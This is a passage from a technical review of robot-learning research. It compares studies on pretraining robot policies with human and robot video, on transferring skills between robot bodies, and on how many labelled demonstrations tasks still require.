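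The error in predicting people's movements did not fall with more video, and with the most video it was about 4% higher. This supports Dyna's view that the added video helped specifically with the change of body.

The starting error of 0.340 looks odd, however, because a model in Dyna's main series had an error of only 0.180 after training on 1,000 hours, compared with 50,000 for this one. Most likely, the 0.340 model learned only to predict actions. Models of that kind overfit badly, according to the summary, and models that learned video and actions together beat them on all 39 robot tasks. If so, much of the drop in the table comes from having a video objective at all. In a second experiment, with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 hours of video cut the error from 0.10 to 0.084. That is a 16% reduction for a very large amount of video, although the baselines of these experiments are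 hard to reconcile.

Neither experiment counted completed tasks, and Dyna's main series showed that error is only a loose guide to them.

Dyna's result is consistent with that of Ma and colleagues, because a model can need both the video objective and action labels. When Ma's group removed the action labels but kept the video objective, performance collapsed in new scenes. Dyna apparently kept the action labels and removed the video objective, which also hurt performance.

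In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapted Wan2.2 to robot demonstrations with and without the task of predicting the coming frames. Without it, success on RoboTwin fell from 91.8% to 83.8%, and success at handing a block from one arm to the other fell from 95% to 58% in plain scenes. On LIBERO, an easier simulated benchmark, success fell from 97.6% to 93.5%. A real robot trained on 60 hours of towel folding succeeded only 10% of the time without video prediction, much less often than the versions trained with it. These results show that predicting video helps a robot learn more from labelled data, but the frames all came from the labelled demonstrations, so the experiments didn't test what unlabelled video would add.

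### Imagining the future at run time

Yuan and colleagues mainly asked whether a world-action model has to generate video of the future while the robot is working. Their model learns to predict video during training but skips that step afterwards and chooses actions from features of the current frame. This takes 190 milliseconds, against 810 for a version that generates the video first. Average success on RoboTwin was 91.8% without generating video and 91.3% with it, but the two versions differed much more on some tasks. For example, generating video first cut success at pressing a stapler from 90% to 50% in plain scenes, possibly because errors in the predicted video led to worse actions.

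The training data included 25,000 demonstrations with randomized scenes, so even the randomized tests resembled the training data. Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, repeated the comparison with the same video generator and an action network of the same size, but tested the two policies on tasks and places absent from the training data. After training on DROID, the policy that generated video of the future before acting succeeded in 48 of 60 attempts on a real robot, and the policy that skipped this step succeeded in 8. In simulation the rates were 96.7% and 9.2%. The policy that skipped video generation often handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after a missed grasp.

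Each paper's result favours its own design, and the 87-point gap may partly reflect a version that was poorly suited to DROID. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters the objects, starting positions and instructions of LIBERO, the gap was only 3 to 7 points. Ma and colleagues provide a useful check because they trained a single model that can act with or without generating video first. Generating the video raised its success from 73.4% to 82.0% in familiar scenes and from 48.4% to 57.0% with new backgrounds. Since the weights were identical, the whole gain came from generating the video. The model had only 2,500 demonstrations, all in plain scenes, less than a tenth of what Yuan's group used on the same benchmark, so generating video may matter more when robot data are limited as well as when the setting is new.

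Kapoor and colleagues also show that the robot can act without a finished video. Flow matching turns random noise into a future clip, and running the process backwards finds the noise that would have produced a given clip. During training, they convert the future clip from each demonstration into its noise, run the video model for a single pass from that noise, and let the action network learn from what the model computes. When the robot runs, they draw fresh noise and do one pass. In the cup example, the noise determines whether the gripper goes left or right, and the single pass gives the action network enough information to follow that choice. The method's success rate came close to that of generating the full clip, with about a sixth of the delay.

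### What separates the successes from the failures

Some experiments with unlabelled video have still produced large gains. Training on 120,000 hours of video raised ZimaBlue's success on new tasks from 46.1% to 77.8%. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 10 to 20 minutes of video-only demonstrations from people or another robot improved DreamZero's performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 40 to about 57.

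| Experiment | Video without action labels | Data with action labels | Forecast used when acting? | Effect of the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 1,000 hours of people | 2,500 simulated robot demonstrations | No | Little |
| Lin and colleagues | Codes from people and robots | About 1,700 robot hours | No | None |
| Dyna | 50,000 hours of people | 50,000 hours of people | No | Lower action error |
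| ZimaBlue | 120,000 hours of people and robots | Over 6,000 robot hours | Yes | 32 points more success |
| DreamZero | 10–20 minutes of people or another robot | Varied robot recordings | Yes | Over 42% better, relative |

The amount of robot data can't explain the pattern on its own. Latent actions stopped helping as robot data grew, while ZimaBlue's video helped a lot even when added to thousands of hours of robot data. This may be because the two methods work differently. Real action labels can replace latent actions, but a video forecast has to be translated into motor commands, and 2,500 demonstrations may be too few to learn that translation well.

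The policy's base model could also matter, since Toyota's was a vision-language model and the others were video generators. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Ma's group used the same generator as ZimaBlue and got a very different result. The kind of video is a more likely explanation. ZimaBlue's video included robots, some of them filmed on the same set-up as its tests, and footage of the same robot arm should be easier to use than footage of human hands. DreamZero's gain from video of people suggests that robot footage isn't essential, at least for a model that has already learned how frames and actions relate.

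Of the differences in the table, the use of forecasts best matches the successes, since both large gains in task success came from policies that use a forecast when choosing actions. Dyna's model benefited without generating video at run time, but the only evidence is a lower prediction error. The five experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference is responsible for the gains.

An experiment to settle the question would start from one video generator and one collection of human film. It would vary the labelled robot data from 50 to 5,000 hours and, at each amount, build policies with and without access to the generator's forecast. Within each combination, it would compare no extra video, video alone, and the same video with hand labels. All the models would get the same number of training steps and be scored on the tasks they completed in new places. If video alone caught up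 with hand-labelled video as the robot data grew, advocates of raw video would be right that a modest connecting layer is enough, and the experiment would show how small that layer could be.

A small part of this can already be done, because Ma and colleagues have released their video and pre-training code. Somebody could repeat their video-only run with the version of the model that generates frames before it acts. If its score with new backgrounds rose well above 29.2%, the score of the same model without human video, then the poor result came largely from a policy that couldn't use its own forecasts. If it didn't, hand labels would be contributing something that video alone does not.

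## Does experience in one body help another?

Hand labels let robots learn from video of people, whose bodies differ from theirs. Roboticists first tried learning across bodies with data from other robots. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration, which Google DeepMind organized, pooled 60 existing data sets into more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. The group retrained Google's RT-2 on some of this data, and the new version did about three times as well as the original on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. Most large robot policies since then, including π0, have been trained on data from several bodies.

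Another body's experience could help a robot learn faster from its own demonstrations, do a task that only the other body has practised, or work without any recordings of its own body. Each benefit needs a separate test, because a policy can show one without the others.

### Borrowing from other robots

In a Toyota study, Lin and colleagues supplemented Toyota's own data with 1,150 hours from Open X-Embodiment in the same action format, covering 12 robot set-ups and 924 tasks. The extra data made policies more robust to changes in appearance and better at new tasks and at following instructions, but performance on familiar tasks didn't change significantly.

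The gains were largest when the policy trained on the other robots first and then only on Toyota's. Keeping the other robots' data in the second phase barely improved instruction following. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on varied bodies first teaches general features, and that the policy then does better to specialize in the body it will use. Vision-language data still helped in the second phase, and the language-based additions improved performance on new tasks and instructions more than other robots' data did.

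Google DeepMind's models have moved from adapting a policy to each new body towards sharing skills between bodies. The policy in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) was trained on the robot actions of one two-armed machine, ALOHA 2, and needed fine-tuning for each new robot. After fine-tuning for a pair of Franka arms, it succeeded 63% of the time on average. It also coped with visual disturbances, new starting positions and differently shaped objects much better than a policy trained on a single task, so some of its robustness had transferred from ALOHA.

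*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a successor that controls ALOHA, the Franka pair and a humanoid called Apollo with one set of weights. Its training used data from all three and a method called Motion Transfer, which the report describes only in outline. Each robot was then tested on tasks for which only a different robot had training data. Versions trained on a single robot's data did poorly, and the full version did significantly better.

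The benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. ALOHA had plenty, and adding the other robots' data helped little until the engineers also used Motion Transfer. The Franka pair had a moderate amount and gained from both the added data and Motion Transfer. Apollo had the least and gained most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer added less, perhaps because a humanoid is too unlike the other two. All three robots were in the training data, so the test shows that tasks can transfer between robots the model was already trained to control.

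*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a newer version as the company's most capable VLA, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. These qualities don't show how well skills transfer between bodies, so the 1.5 tests are more useful evidence here.

### A robot with no recordings of its own

Controlling an unfamiliar body is much harder. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) tested five published VLAs on three robot arms without fine-tuning, and all five scored zero. One arm was a Franka, as in the DROID set-up, but with a different gripper and wrist camera. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID did well on the original set-up but failed on this one.

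The usual remedy is to describe every robot's actions as movements of its end effector. Zha and colleagues argue that how the policy's backbone learns those movements also matters. Their model, LAP-3B, writes them as ordinary sentences. If a gripper moves 4.8 cm forward and 2.1 cm left and turns 21.6 degrees counterclockwise over one chunk of actions, a simple program rounds the totals and writes "move forward 5 cm, move left 2 cm, rotate counterclockwise 22 degrees". The vision-language model learns to produce that sentence from the images and the instruction. Half the sentences describe the movement relative to the robot's base and half relative to the gripper, and the prompt states which.

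A separate action expert learns the exact movements by flow matching. As in knowledge insulation, its errors don't alter the backbone, and only the expert runs when the robot is operating. The researchers also trained a second model with the same design and data but with FAST tokens in place of sentences, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled.

Each policy attempted two tasks 20 times each on each of the three unfamiliar arms, or 120 attempts in all. The tasks included pulling a tissue from a box and pouring from a bowl. LAP-3B succeeded in about 52% of attempts, roughly twice the rate of the best comparison policy. Its lead was smaller on the familiar DROID set-up, at about 15 percentage points. It also predicted the recorded actions of unfamiliar robots with about 10% less error than the FAST version.

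The sentences differ from FAST tokens in two ways, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. They use words the backbone already knows, which is the explanation Zha and colleagues prefer. They also give only the net movement to the nearest centimetre, while FAST tokens preserve almost every detail of the path. Much of that detail, such as how an arm speeds up and slows down, is specific to one robot. The Toyota researchers suspected that exact tokens made their policies worse at new tasks for a similar reason.

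A policy can also predict the object's motion instead of the robot's. *PointPilot* (2026) presents a model that predicts the 3D paths of points on the object. Conventional geometry and each robot's own controller then turn those paths into commands. In simulation, the model's success rate fell by 10.4 percentage points when it moved from ALOHA to an ARX robot and by 16.6 on a Piper robot, without any data from either new robot. The success rate of X-VLA, a policy designed to work across bodies, fell by 11.4 points on ARX and 64.7 on Piper. Piper looks less like ALOHA than ARX does, so X-VLA's larger drop on Piper may come largely from the robot's unfamiliar appearance. However, *PointPilot* and X-VLA are different systems, and X-VLA was one of the policies that scored zero in Zha and colleagues' trials.

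### People as one more robot

In December 2025, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested whether a person could be treated as another body in the training mixture. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, they fine-tuned π0.5 on recordings of people and checked whether the robot learned things that only the people had shown. Levine, a co-author, had argued earlier that year that film of people can only supplement robot data.

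The people wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and repeated each task many times, as teleoperators do. Software estimated the head's path and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers labelled hand movements the same way as robot arm movements, and used head movement in place of a robot's base movement. They didn't label how far the hand was open, because that is hard to judge when fingers are wrapped around an object, so the policy had to learn to use its gripper from robot data alone.

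The fine-tuning data was half human data for the new situation and half robot data for the most similar task the robots had done. The comparison policy was fine-tuned on only the robot data.

| Test | What only the human data showed | Human data | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | A new kitchen | 3 hours | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | A new home | 3 hours | 25% | 50% |
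| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 3 hours | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 5 hours | 57% | 78% |

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), the company's summary of the study, gives the overall gain as about twofold. That fits the spice rack and the dresser, but the four scores in the table average 42% without human data and 66% with it, a gain of about 1.6 times. The egg result may be the most interesting, because the robot could already pick up and place eggs but had not learned to sort them. With two cartons, random placement gets about half the eggs right, so 57% is little better than guessing.

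Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with versions of the model pre-trained on different amounts of robot data. One started from the plain vision-language model, with no robot data. Others had pre-trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the company's range of scenes and tasks for the target robots, and a final version added data from many other robots to the full 100%. Human data didn't help the versions with 0% or 25%. It clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and helped most when the pre-training included other robots. On the dresser task, human data didn't help even at 50%, and may have hurt.

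In the egg task, the score stopped improving after about 60% of the robot pre-training data, but it kept rising when the fine-tuning data included human video. More robot data had therefore made the model better at learning from people, although no robot had shown it how to sort the eggs.

To look for an explanation, the researchers plotted the model's features using t-SNE, a method that places long lists of numbers on a flat map so that similar lists land close together. Human and robot clips formed separate groups without robot pre-training but overlapped after diverse pre-training. This is only limited evidence against Levine's earlier argument that more powerful models would get better at telling surrogate data from real data, because his argument concerned the size of the model and this experiment varied its training data.

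Poor grip may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Human data without gripper labels can't teach a robot to pick up an egg. If a version with little pre-training keeps dropping eggs, its score will stay low even if it has learned which carton each egg belongs in. The lack of benefit at 0% and 25% could then reflect poor grip instead of a failure to learn from people. Scoring the robot's choice of carton separately from its grip would distinguish the two.

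Kareer and colleagues also compared the human video with robot demonstrations of the new situations. For the eggs and the dresser, a similar amount of data from the target robot did about as well as the human data. For clearing the table, robot data did much better. The paper gives 25% with human data and 65% with robot data here, which doesn't match the 63% in its main results, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

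The researchers then recorded 400 demonstrations of table clearing, about seven and a half hours, on a different robot arm, a UR5. For this task at least, these helped the target robot about as much as the three hours of human film did, but neither helped as much as the target robot's own data.

### Equal hours of robots and people

Kareer and colleagues used a few hours of human data for fine-tuning. Two later studies compared thousands of hours of human and robot data for pre-training.

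In HumanScale, Ma, Bi and colleagues pre-trained one copy of a world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of human video with estimated hand motion, and another on the same number of hours of data from various robots. They fine-tuned both on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks on an AgiBot robot, and measured how accurately each predicted the robot's recorded actions on those tasks and on 25 others.

| Error after fine-tuning | No such pre-training | 5,000 robot hours | 5,000 human hours |
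|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 familiar tasks | about 0.0103 | 0.0071 | 0.0067 |
| The 25 new tasks | about 0.0268 | 0.0254 | 0.0204 |

Human video and robot data both helped with familiar tasks. On new tasks, human video cut the error by about a quarter, while robot data cut it by only about 5%, and 5,000 hours of robot data did no better than smaller amounts.

The abstract makes the comparison look stronger than it is. Ma, Bi and colleagues write in it that, with the same amount of pre-training data, human video gives 24% lower error and real-robot success rates that are 52.5% and 90% higher, but all three figures are relative to a model with neither kind of pre-training. Compared with robot pre-training, human video lowers error by about 20%. The real-robot trials didn't include a model pre-trained on robots. The model pre-trained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of those trials with familiar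 objects and 90% with new ones.

The test may also have favoured human video. The researchers excluded every fine-tuning and test task from the robot pre-training data, so the model could not have learned those tasks from it. They could hardly do the same for video of everyday life, in which people must often have put down cups and sorted fruit.

In Open-HumanWAM, Ma and colleagues also measured task completion in the RoboTwin simulator. They pre-trained models on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 hours of either human video or robot recordings, using only head-camera footage for both, and fine-tuned all of them on the same robot demonstrations. At 100 hours, robot data had a small lead in changed scenes but not in familiar ones. From 500 hours up, human video led in every condition. At 5,000 hours, models pre-trained on human video scored 52.3% with new backgrounds, compared with 45.6% for robot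 data, and 27.6% with everything randomized, compared with 22.4%. A model pre-trained on 1,000 hours of human video beat the one pre-trained on 5,000 hours of robot data in all three conditions.

With 2,500 attempts per condition, these gaps are too large to be chance. But they also reflect where people collected the data. The human video became more varied with every increase and covered 2,953 scenes at 5,000 hours. Nearly all the robot data came from AgiBot World and ABC-130K, and all of AgiBot World covers only 106 scenes. Robot recordings from thousands of different homes might do much better. The result is best read as a comparison of the human and robot data that laboratories can get today, not as proof that robots learn better from human bodies than from robot bodies.

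Adding human data to robot data can also help. For HumanWAM-Goal, a later model that takes a picture of the desired result as an extra input, Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data. Without fine-tuning, the success rate on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%.

### Does robot data have to come first?

Ma and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues with EgoScale, first trained their models on human data, and their robots improved. These results seem to contradict a finding from Physical Intelligence. Kareer and colleagues found that human data didn't help until the model had trained on a wide range of robot data.

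The amount of human data is one possible explanation. Physical Intelligence used 14 hours in total, while the smallest collection in Open-HumanWAM had 100 hours. A larger collection might teach the model enough about handling objects to make up for the missing robot data.

The two groups also used human data for different purposes. In the Open-HumanWAM tests, the robot had 50 demonstrations of every task, and human video mainly helped it cope when the scene changed. In Physical Intelligence's tests, human video was the only source for the new part of the task, such as the rule for sorting eggs, which nobody had demonstrated on the robot.

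A third study shows that neither of these is a complete explanation. *Translation as a Bridging Action* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, tested human data on the same hard problem, with about the same number of hours per task. The robot had two arms with grippers, and its own data, about 72 hours, covered only picking up objects and putting them into containers. The human data was about three hours of video for each of 15 other tasks, such as opening a microwave or hanging up a mug.

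A policy trained only on the pick-and-place data did very badly on these tasks. Adding the human video raised success to 22.5%, even though the policy started from a plain vision-language model with no earlier robot training. That starting point is close to the 0% condition in which Physical Intelligence found no benefit. When Chen and colleagues first pre-trained the model on about 600 hours of human video, success rose to 38.3%. Each figure comes from 120 attempts, so the rise is probably real.

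What Chen and colleagues had, and Physical Intelligence deliberately left out, was an explicit link between human and robot movements. From the human film they used only the change in the wrist's position:

$$\Delta p_{t+i} = p^{(t)}_{t+i} - p^{(t)}_{t}$$

Here $p^{(t)}_{t+i}$ is the wrist's position $i$ steps later, measured from where the head camera was at time $t$. This gives three numbers per hand, with no rotation. Every position in the chunk is measured from the camera's starting position, so later head turns don't count as hand movement. Robot recordings provide both these three numbers and the gripper's full movement, so during training the policy sometimes had to predict one and sometimes both. It could learn from the robot which full movement goes with a given change in position and apply that to changes in position it had seen only in people. Removing the three numbers from the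 robot's training reduced success from 38.3% to 12.5%.

EgoScale linked the human and robot bodies differently, through recordings of people and a robot doing the same 344 tasks. Robot pre-training seems to be another way to link them, and it suits Physical Intelligence because it already has the data. If so, human data can come first or last, but at some point the training must show the model how human movements correspond to the robot's. The kind of model doesn't explain the difference, since the policies at ByteDance, at Physical Intelligence and in EgoScale are all VLAs.

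This explanation is uncertain because the studies also differ in robots, tasks and scoring. A direct test would repeat Physical Intelligence's 0% condition from a model pre-trained on thousands of hours of human video, once with a link like Chen and colleagues' and once without. If human video of the new situations helped only with the link, the order of the data wouldn't matter much. If it helped in both cases, the amount of human video would be the better explanation.

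### What crosses and what stays behind

Averages over whole tasks hide the fact that some parts of a skill cross between bodies much more easily than others.

| Part of the skill | From a person to a robot | From one robot to another |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and the order of steps | Well | Well |
| Path of the wrist | Position fairly well, rotation poorly | Fairly well, in a shared description |
| Finger and gripper control | Poorly to a gripper, better to a human-like hand | Best when the grippers match |
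| Camera views | Poorly, unless the views match | Poorly, unless the views match |
| Joint-level dynamics | Not at all | Hardly |

Goals can transfer between bodies without any movement. Ma and colleagues found that a fine-tuned HumanWAM-Goal could follow a goal picture taken from a person's head camera, with human hands in it. But a robot also has to reach the goal. When π0.5 tidies a home, one part of the model names the next step and another carries it out. Kareer and colleagues found that giving the human data to only one part worked less well than giving it to both. When only the planning part was trained on human data, the robot was told to pick up a spice bottle but went for one already on the tray. When only the movement part was trained on it, the planning part kept giving the instruction to pick up a bottle long after the robot had done so.

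Chen and colleagues tested how well human wrist movement transfers to a robot. Training on wrist position alone gave a 22.5% success rate, compared with 12.5% for position and rotation together. Ten of the twelve extra successes came from the six microwave tasks, where rotation labels made the robot approach with a twisted wrist, so the advantage may be narrower than it appears from the averages. People can turn a handle with their fingers while the wrist stays at almost any angle, but a gripper has to line up with the handle. Without rotation labels, however, the robot often reached the drawer handle but failed to turn its wrist to grip it.

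They also estimated how much performance is lost when a robot learns from a different body. They replaced the human film with 100 robot demonstrations per task, used only the wrist positions from these, and kept the rest of the method the same. Success rose from 38.3% to 55.8%. The 17.5-point gap reflects the different look of human hands, the errors in tracking them and the missing wrist cameras. The remaining failures happened even with robot demonstrations, so better film of people wouldn't remove them.

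Gripping is harder to transfer from one body to another. Physical Intelligence avoided the problem by taking gripper movements only from robots, which works when some robot has already handled similar objects. Chen and colleagues asked people to hold their hands like grippers and labelled when the hands closed, but their robot still had trouble picking up thin objects such as straws. A robot with human-like fingers can use more of people's hand movements, as EgoScale's results with 22-joint hands show. Transfer between robots is easier when their hardware matches. Zha and colleagues note that another policy, RDT2, also works on new arms without fine-tuning, but only if the arms have the same gripper and wrist camera used to collect its training data.

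Adding camera views can undo the benefits of pre-training even when the movements would have transferred. When Ma and colleagues added wrist views during fine-tuning, the score of the model version that acts from the current frame fell from 22.5% to between 12.9% and 14.8% with everything randomized, but barely changed in the scenes used for the demonstrations. A likely reason is that the demonstrations showed wrist views only in plain scenes, so the policy came to depend on views it had never seen in varied surroundings.

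With the wrist views, the version that predicts frames before acting scored 90.6% in familiar scenes, up from 88.5% without them. It did best when it used all three views but predicted only the head view. Mid-training on video of people wearing wrist cameras then raised its score with new backgrounds from 59.5% to 61.2%, but a gain of this size could be due to chance. Kareer and colleagues also found that wrist cameras on people helped on two of their four tasks, the dresser and the table, and made little difference on the other two.

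At the level of joints, even a perfect copy of the wrist's path leaves work to do. Take an arm with two links of equal length $l$ that has to put its gripper at a distance $d$ from the shoulder. The elbow must bend away from straight by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d^2 - 2l^2}{2l^2}$$

To reach 50 cm, an arm with two 40 cm links bends its elbow by 103 degrees, and one with 30 cm links by 67 degrees. An arm with 25 cm links must be straight, and one with shorter links can't reach. Standard software calculates these angles for any arm whose dimensions are known, which is why many policies output hand positions and leave the joint angles to a controller.

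The controller can't account for every difference between robots. Motors respond at different speeds, arms sag under different loads, and a gripper that meets resistance may push on or give way. Video of people contains none of this information, and recordings from another robot only show how that robot behaves. The resulting small errors matter little when a robot drops a towel into a basket, but they can ruin a precise job. For harder tasks, such as hanging a roll of tape on a rack, even LAP-3B needed demonstrations on the new arm. After 20 demonstrations, it got about halfway through the task on average, while the comparison policies needed about two and a half times as many to get that far.

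## How many labelled robot demonstrations are still needed

After twenty demonstrations on a new arm, LAP-3B got only halfway through its hardest tasks. Whether that is enough data depends on the developer's goal, because getting a robot to succeed nearly every time can take far more data than getting it to do the task at all. Published data budgets are hard to compare because some developers count demonstrations, others count minutes, and a budget of "zero" can leave out thousands of hours of other robot recordings.

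### What a demonstration costs in hours

In the Toyota study, Lin and colleagues trained on 53,411 demonstrations totalling 523 hours, an average of about 35 seconds each. Their three long tasks, which average 13 steps, took 93 seconds each.

| Demonstrations per task | At 35 seconds each | At 93 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 50 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| 200 | 1 hour 57 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes |

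These figures cover only the recordings. If resetting scenes and discarding bad attempts takes as long, every figure doubles.

Recording enough demonstrations for one task takes little time, but a generalist robot must learn many tasks, and the total grows with each one. At 50 short demonstrations per task, 1,000 tasks would take about 490 hours of recordings. At 200 long demonstrations per task, they would take nearly 5,200 hours, more than the entire public dataset ABC-130K.

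### No demonstrations of the task

Ma and colleagues tested HumanWAM-Goal, a model that is given a picture of the desired result, on an Astribot S1, a two-armed robot on wheels. The model attempted each of 20 tasks ten times, without fine-tuning or demonstrations of those tasks. All versions of the model trained on the same 14,618 hours of robot data, and three also trained on human video with hand labels.

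| Human data added | Ten easy tasks | Ten hard tasks | All 20 tasks | Tasks done at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 8% | 20.0% | 10 |
| 15,901 hours | 34% | 18% | 26.0% | 14 |
| 45,938 hours | 42% | 19% | 30.5% | 16 |
| 45,938 hours, with robot data as half of every batch | 31% | 27% | 29.0% | 15 |

With 200 attempts per version, the rise from 20.0% to 30.5% is probably real, although either half of the rise, taken alone, could be chance. Results on single tasks are much noisier. As the amount of human data grew, success at lifting a block fell from 80% to 30%, while success at shaking a bottle fell from 60% to 20% and then rose to 90%. No version managed to plug in a cable or to open a drawer and put something inside.

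Ma and colleagues emphasize the last row, where a larger share of robot data in each batch raised success on hard tasks by 8 points. The same change lowered success on easy tasks by 11 points, so the overall average fell slightly.

"Zero" here applies only to demonstrations of the 20 tasks. Every version relied on eight collections of real robot recordings with action labels, more than 1.1 million episodes in all. One operator recording for eight hours a day would need 1,827 days to produce as much. The model also received a picture of the finished scene, which the researchers took from a demonstration by a robot or a person. They therefore needed each task to be done at least once, but did not need to record the movements for training.

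In a simulated test on RoboTwin, the robot was one absent from the pre-training data. Success without any task demonstrations rose from 2.80% to 11.48% as the robot data grew from 2,005 to 14,618 hours. Adding 45,938 hours of human data raised it to 13.94%. Per hour, the extra robot data raised success about 13 times as much as the human data did. This comparison favors the robot data, because the human data was added last and later hours usually help less. Even so, human video alone seems unlikely to produce a robot that works without fine-tuning.

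Even 13.94% was unusually high. Of the 16 other models Ma and colleagues considered, nine could not run on the simulated robot without fine-tuning, for example because their developers had not released the numbers needed to convert the model's outputs into movements. Four ran but never succeeded, and the other three scored between 0.12% and 4.70%. HumanWAM-Goal did have help from its goal pictures, which an image generator drew, guided by a description of the finished state that the researchers wrote by hand for each task.

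A single video of a person doing a task can also partly replace robot demonstrations. In *One-Shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 one such video for a task it had not learned. Their system compares the video with the robot's current view to estimate which stage of the task the robot has reached, then passes this to the part of the policy that chooses movements, without changing the policy's weights. On 26 new RoboTwin tasks, the videos raised the average success rate from 10.5% to 29.5%.

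The policy first trained on robot demonstrations of 13 other RoboTwin tasks, so this budget isn't zero either. For a rough comparison, the ordinary π0.5 averages 58% on RoboTwin after 50 demonstrations of every task. One video seems to be worth roughly a third to a half of that, though the sets of tasks differ.

Some labelled data teaches a policy how to control a robot's body without teaching it any particular task. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of play data, in which an operator handles objects freely instead of repeating a set task. The model could still attempt tasks that nobody had demonstrated. If this works for other policies, a new robot would need one short recording session instead of one for every task. ZimaBlue's 77.8% on twelve new tasks is consistent with this, since the policy had already trained on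 DROID recordings from the same kind of robot.

### From five to fifty

Ma and colleagues tested whether human video can replace robot demonstrations. They took models pre-trained on 0, 500 or 5,000 hours of human video and fine-tuned them on 5, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations per RoboTwin task. With 10 demonstrations per task, the success rate in the same plain scenes as the demonstrations was 34.5% without human video, 44.2% with 500 hours and 50.1% with 5,000 hours.

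Without any human video, going from 10 to 50 robot demonstrations per task raised success from 34.5% to 69.5%. Across the 50 tasks, this took 2,000 extra demonstrations, or about 19 hours of recordings at 35 seconds each. In familiar scenes, those 19 or so hours of robot data raised success more than 5,000 hours of human video did.

The order reverses when the scene changes. With new backgrounds and table textures, a model with 5,000 hours of human video and 5 demonstrations per task beat one with no human video and 50 demonstrations. But scores in these scenes were low and still depended on the number of demonstrations. The 5,000-hour model reached 42.0% with 25 demonstrations and 52.3% with 50. When the lighting, clutter and table height changed too, the score with 10 demonstrations was 8.3%.

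One policy learned all 50 tasks together, so "10 per task" means 500 demonstrations on the same robot. Many of the tasks also share movements such as grasping and placing. A developer who records only 10 demonstrations of one isolated task should therefore expect worse performance.

Human video also helped most in changed conditions on a real two-armed robot with 50 demonstrations per task. Adding 50,000 hours of it raised towel-folding successes from 5 to 8 out of 10 attempts in familiar conditions, and from 1 to 6 with a new tablecloth or lighting.

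How well a model performs with 50 demonstrations per task depends heavily on the tasks. With that many, HumanWAM-Vanilla reached 92.08% on RoboTwin in plain scenes. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark, it averaged 14.17% with 100 demonstrations per training task. Some RoboDojo tasks require memory or arithmetic, which the model has no special means of handling. But it also reached only 20.5% on the tasks that test precision, where more demonstrations might be expected to help.

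Company announcements give the smallest amounts of training data in minutes. gmagazine reports that DYNA-2 reached 50% success with the bottle cap using about 10 minutes of data. If twisting off a cap takes 12 seconds, that may be equivalent to 50 demonstrations, the same number that Ma and colleagues used for each task.

The bottle cap was also at the low end of Dyna's demonstration budgets. The upper limit of 10 hours per task is about 1,000 demonstrations at 35 seconds each, and DYNA-2 still averaged only 53%.

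Runway's claim that Praxis-1 needs only light fine-tuning can't be placed on this scale without the number of demonstrations and the success rate for each task.

### Hundreds for long tasks

Lin and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations for each of three long jobs on a pair of Franka arms: packing items into a string bag, pouring ingredients into soup, and putting away clean dishes. The jobs included capping a bottle, scooping with a spatula and fitting a wine glass into a rack. They fine-tuned three policies on the same demonstrations and ran each one 30 times per job.

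The policy pre-trained on all the useful kinds of data completed 90.2% of the work on average. Lin and colleagues report this as a 22.8% improvement over a policy pre-trained only on Toyota's own robot data, and a 42.9% improvement over a policy trained on a single job without pre-training. The rest of the study suggests these gains are relative, in which case the other two policies would have completed about 73% and 63%. If the gains are in percentage points, the figures are about 67% and 47%.

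With 200 demonstrations alone, a policy learned a good part of a 13-step job, and pre-training raised the result well beyond that. The weaker policies usually failed on precision, for example by misaligning a bottle cap, grasping a spatula badly or missing a transparent cup. Surprisingly, the best policy handled these steps consistently, although much of its extra pre-training consisted of pictures, questions and written descriptions. Perhaps a policy that understands the scene better can use its 200 demonstrations to learn fine movement. The best policy's pre-training also included other robots' actions, which may have helped directly.

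The 90.2% is an average of partial credit, so it doesn't show how often the robot finished the whole job, which would matter a great deal to a customer. A robot that missed one step out of 13 on every attempt would average about 92% and never finish the job, while one that completed nine attempts in ten and did nothing on the tenth would average 90%.

Lin and colleagues' 200 long demonstrations come to about 5 hours per task, the same amount that Physical Intelligence used to fine-tune π0 on its simplest tasks. π0's hardest tasks took 100 hours or more, and 100 hours would be nearly 3,900 demonstrations of the length Lin and colleagues used. Xiaomi's four dexterous tasks took less than 10 hours each on average. With today's pre-training, dexterous tasks still usually need hours of demonstrations each.

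### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Collecting more demonstrations is an inefficient way to remove a policy's last failures. If a policy fails once in 20 attempts, a new batch of demonstrations will mostly show situations it already handles, while its own attempts will include the situations that make it fail.

The robot's own attempts also come with perfect action labels, since the computer can record every command it sends. But they include bad actions as well as good ones, and behaviour cloning would copy both, so learning from them this way requires a judgement of which actions were worth copying.

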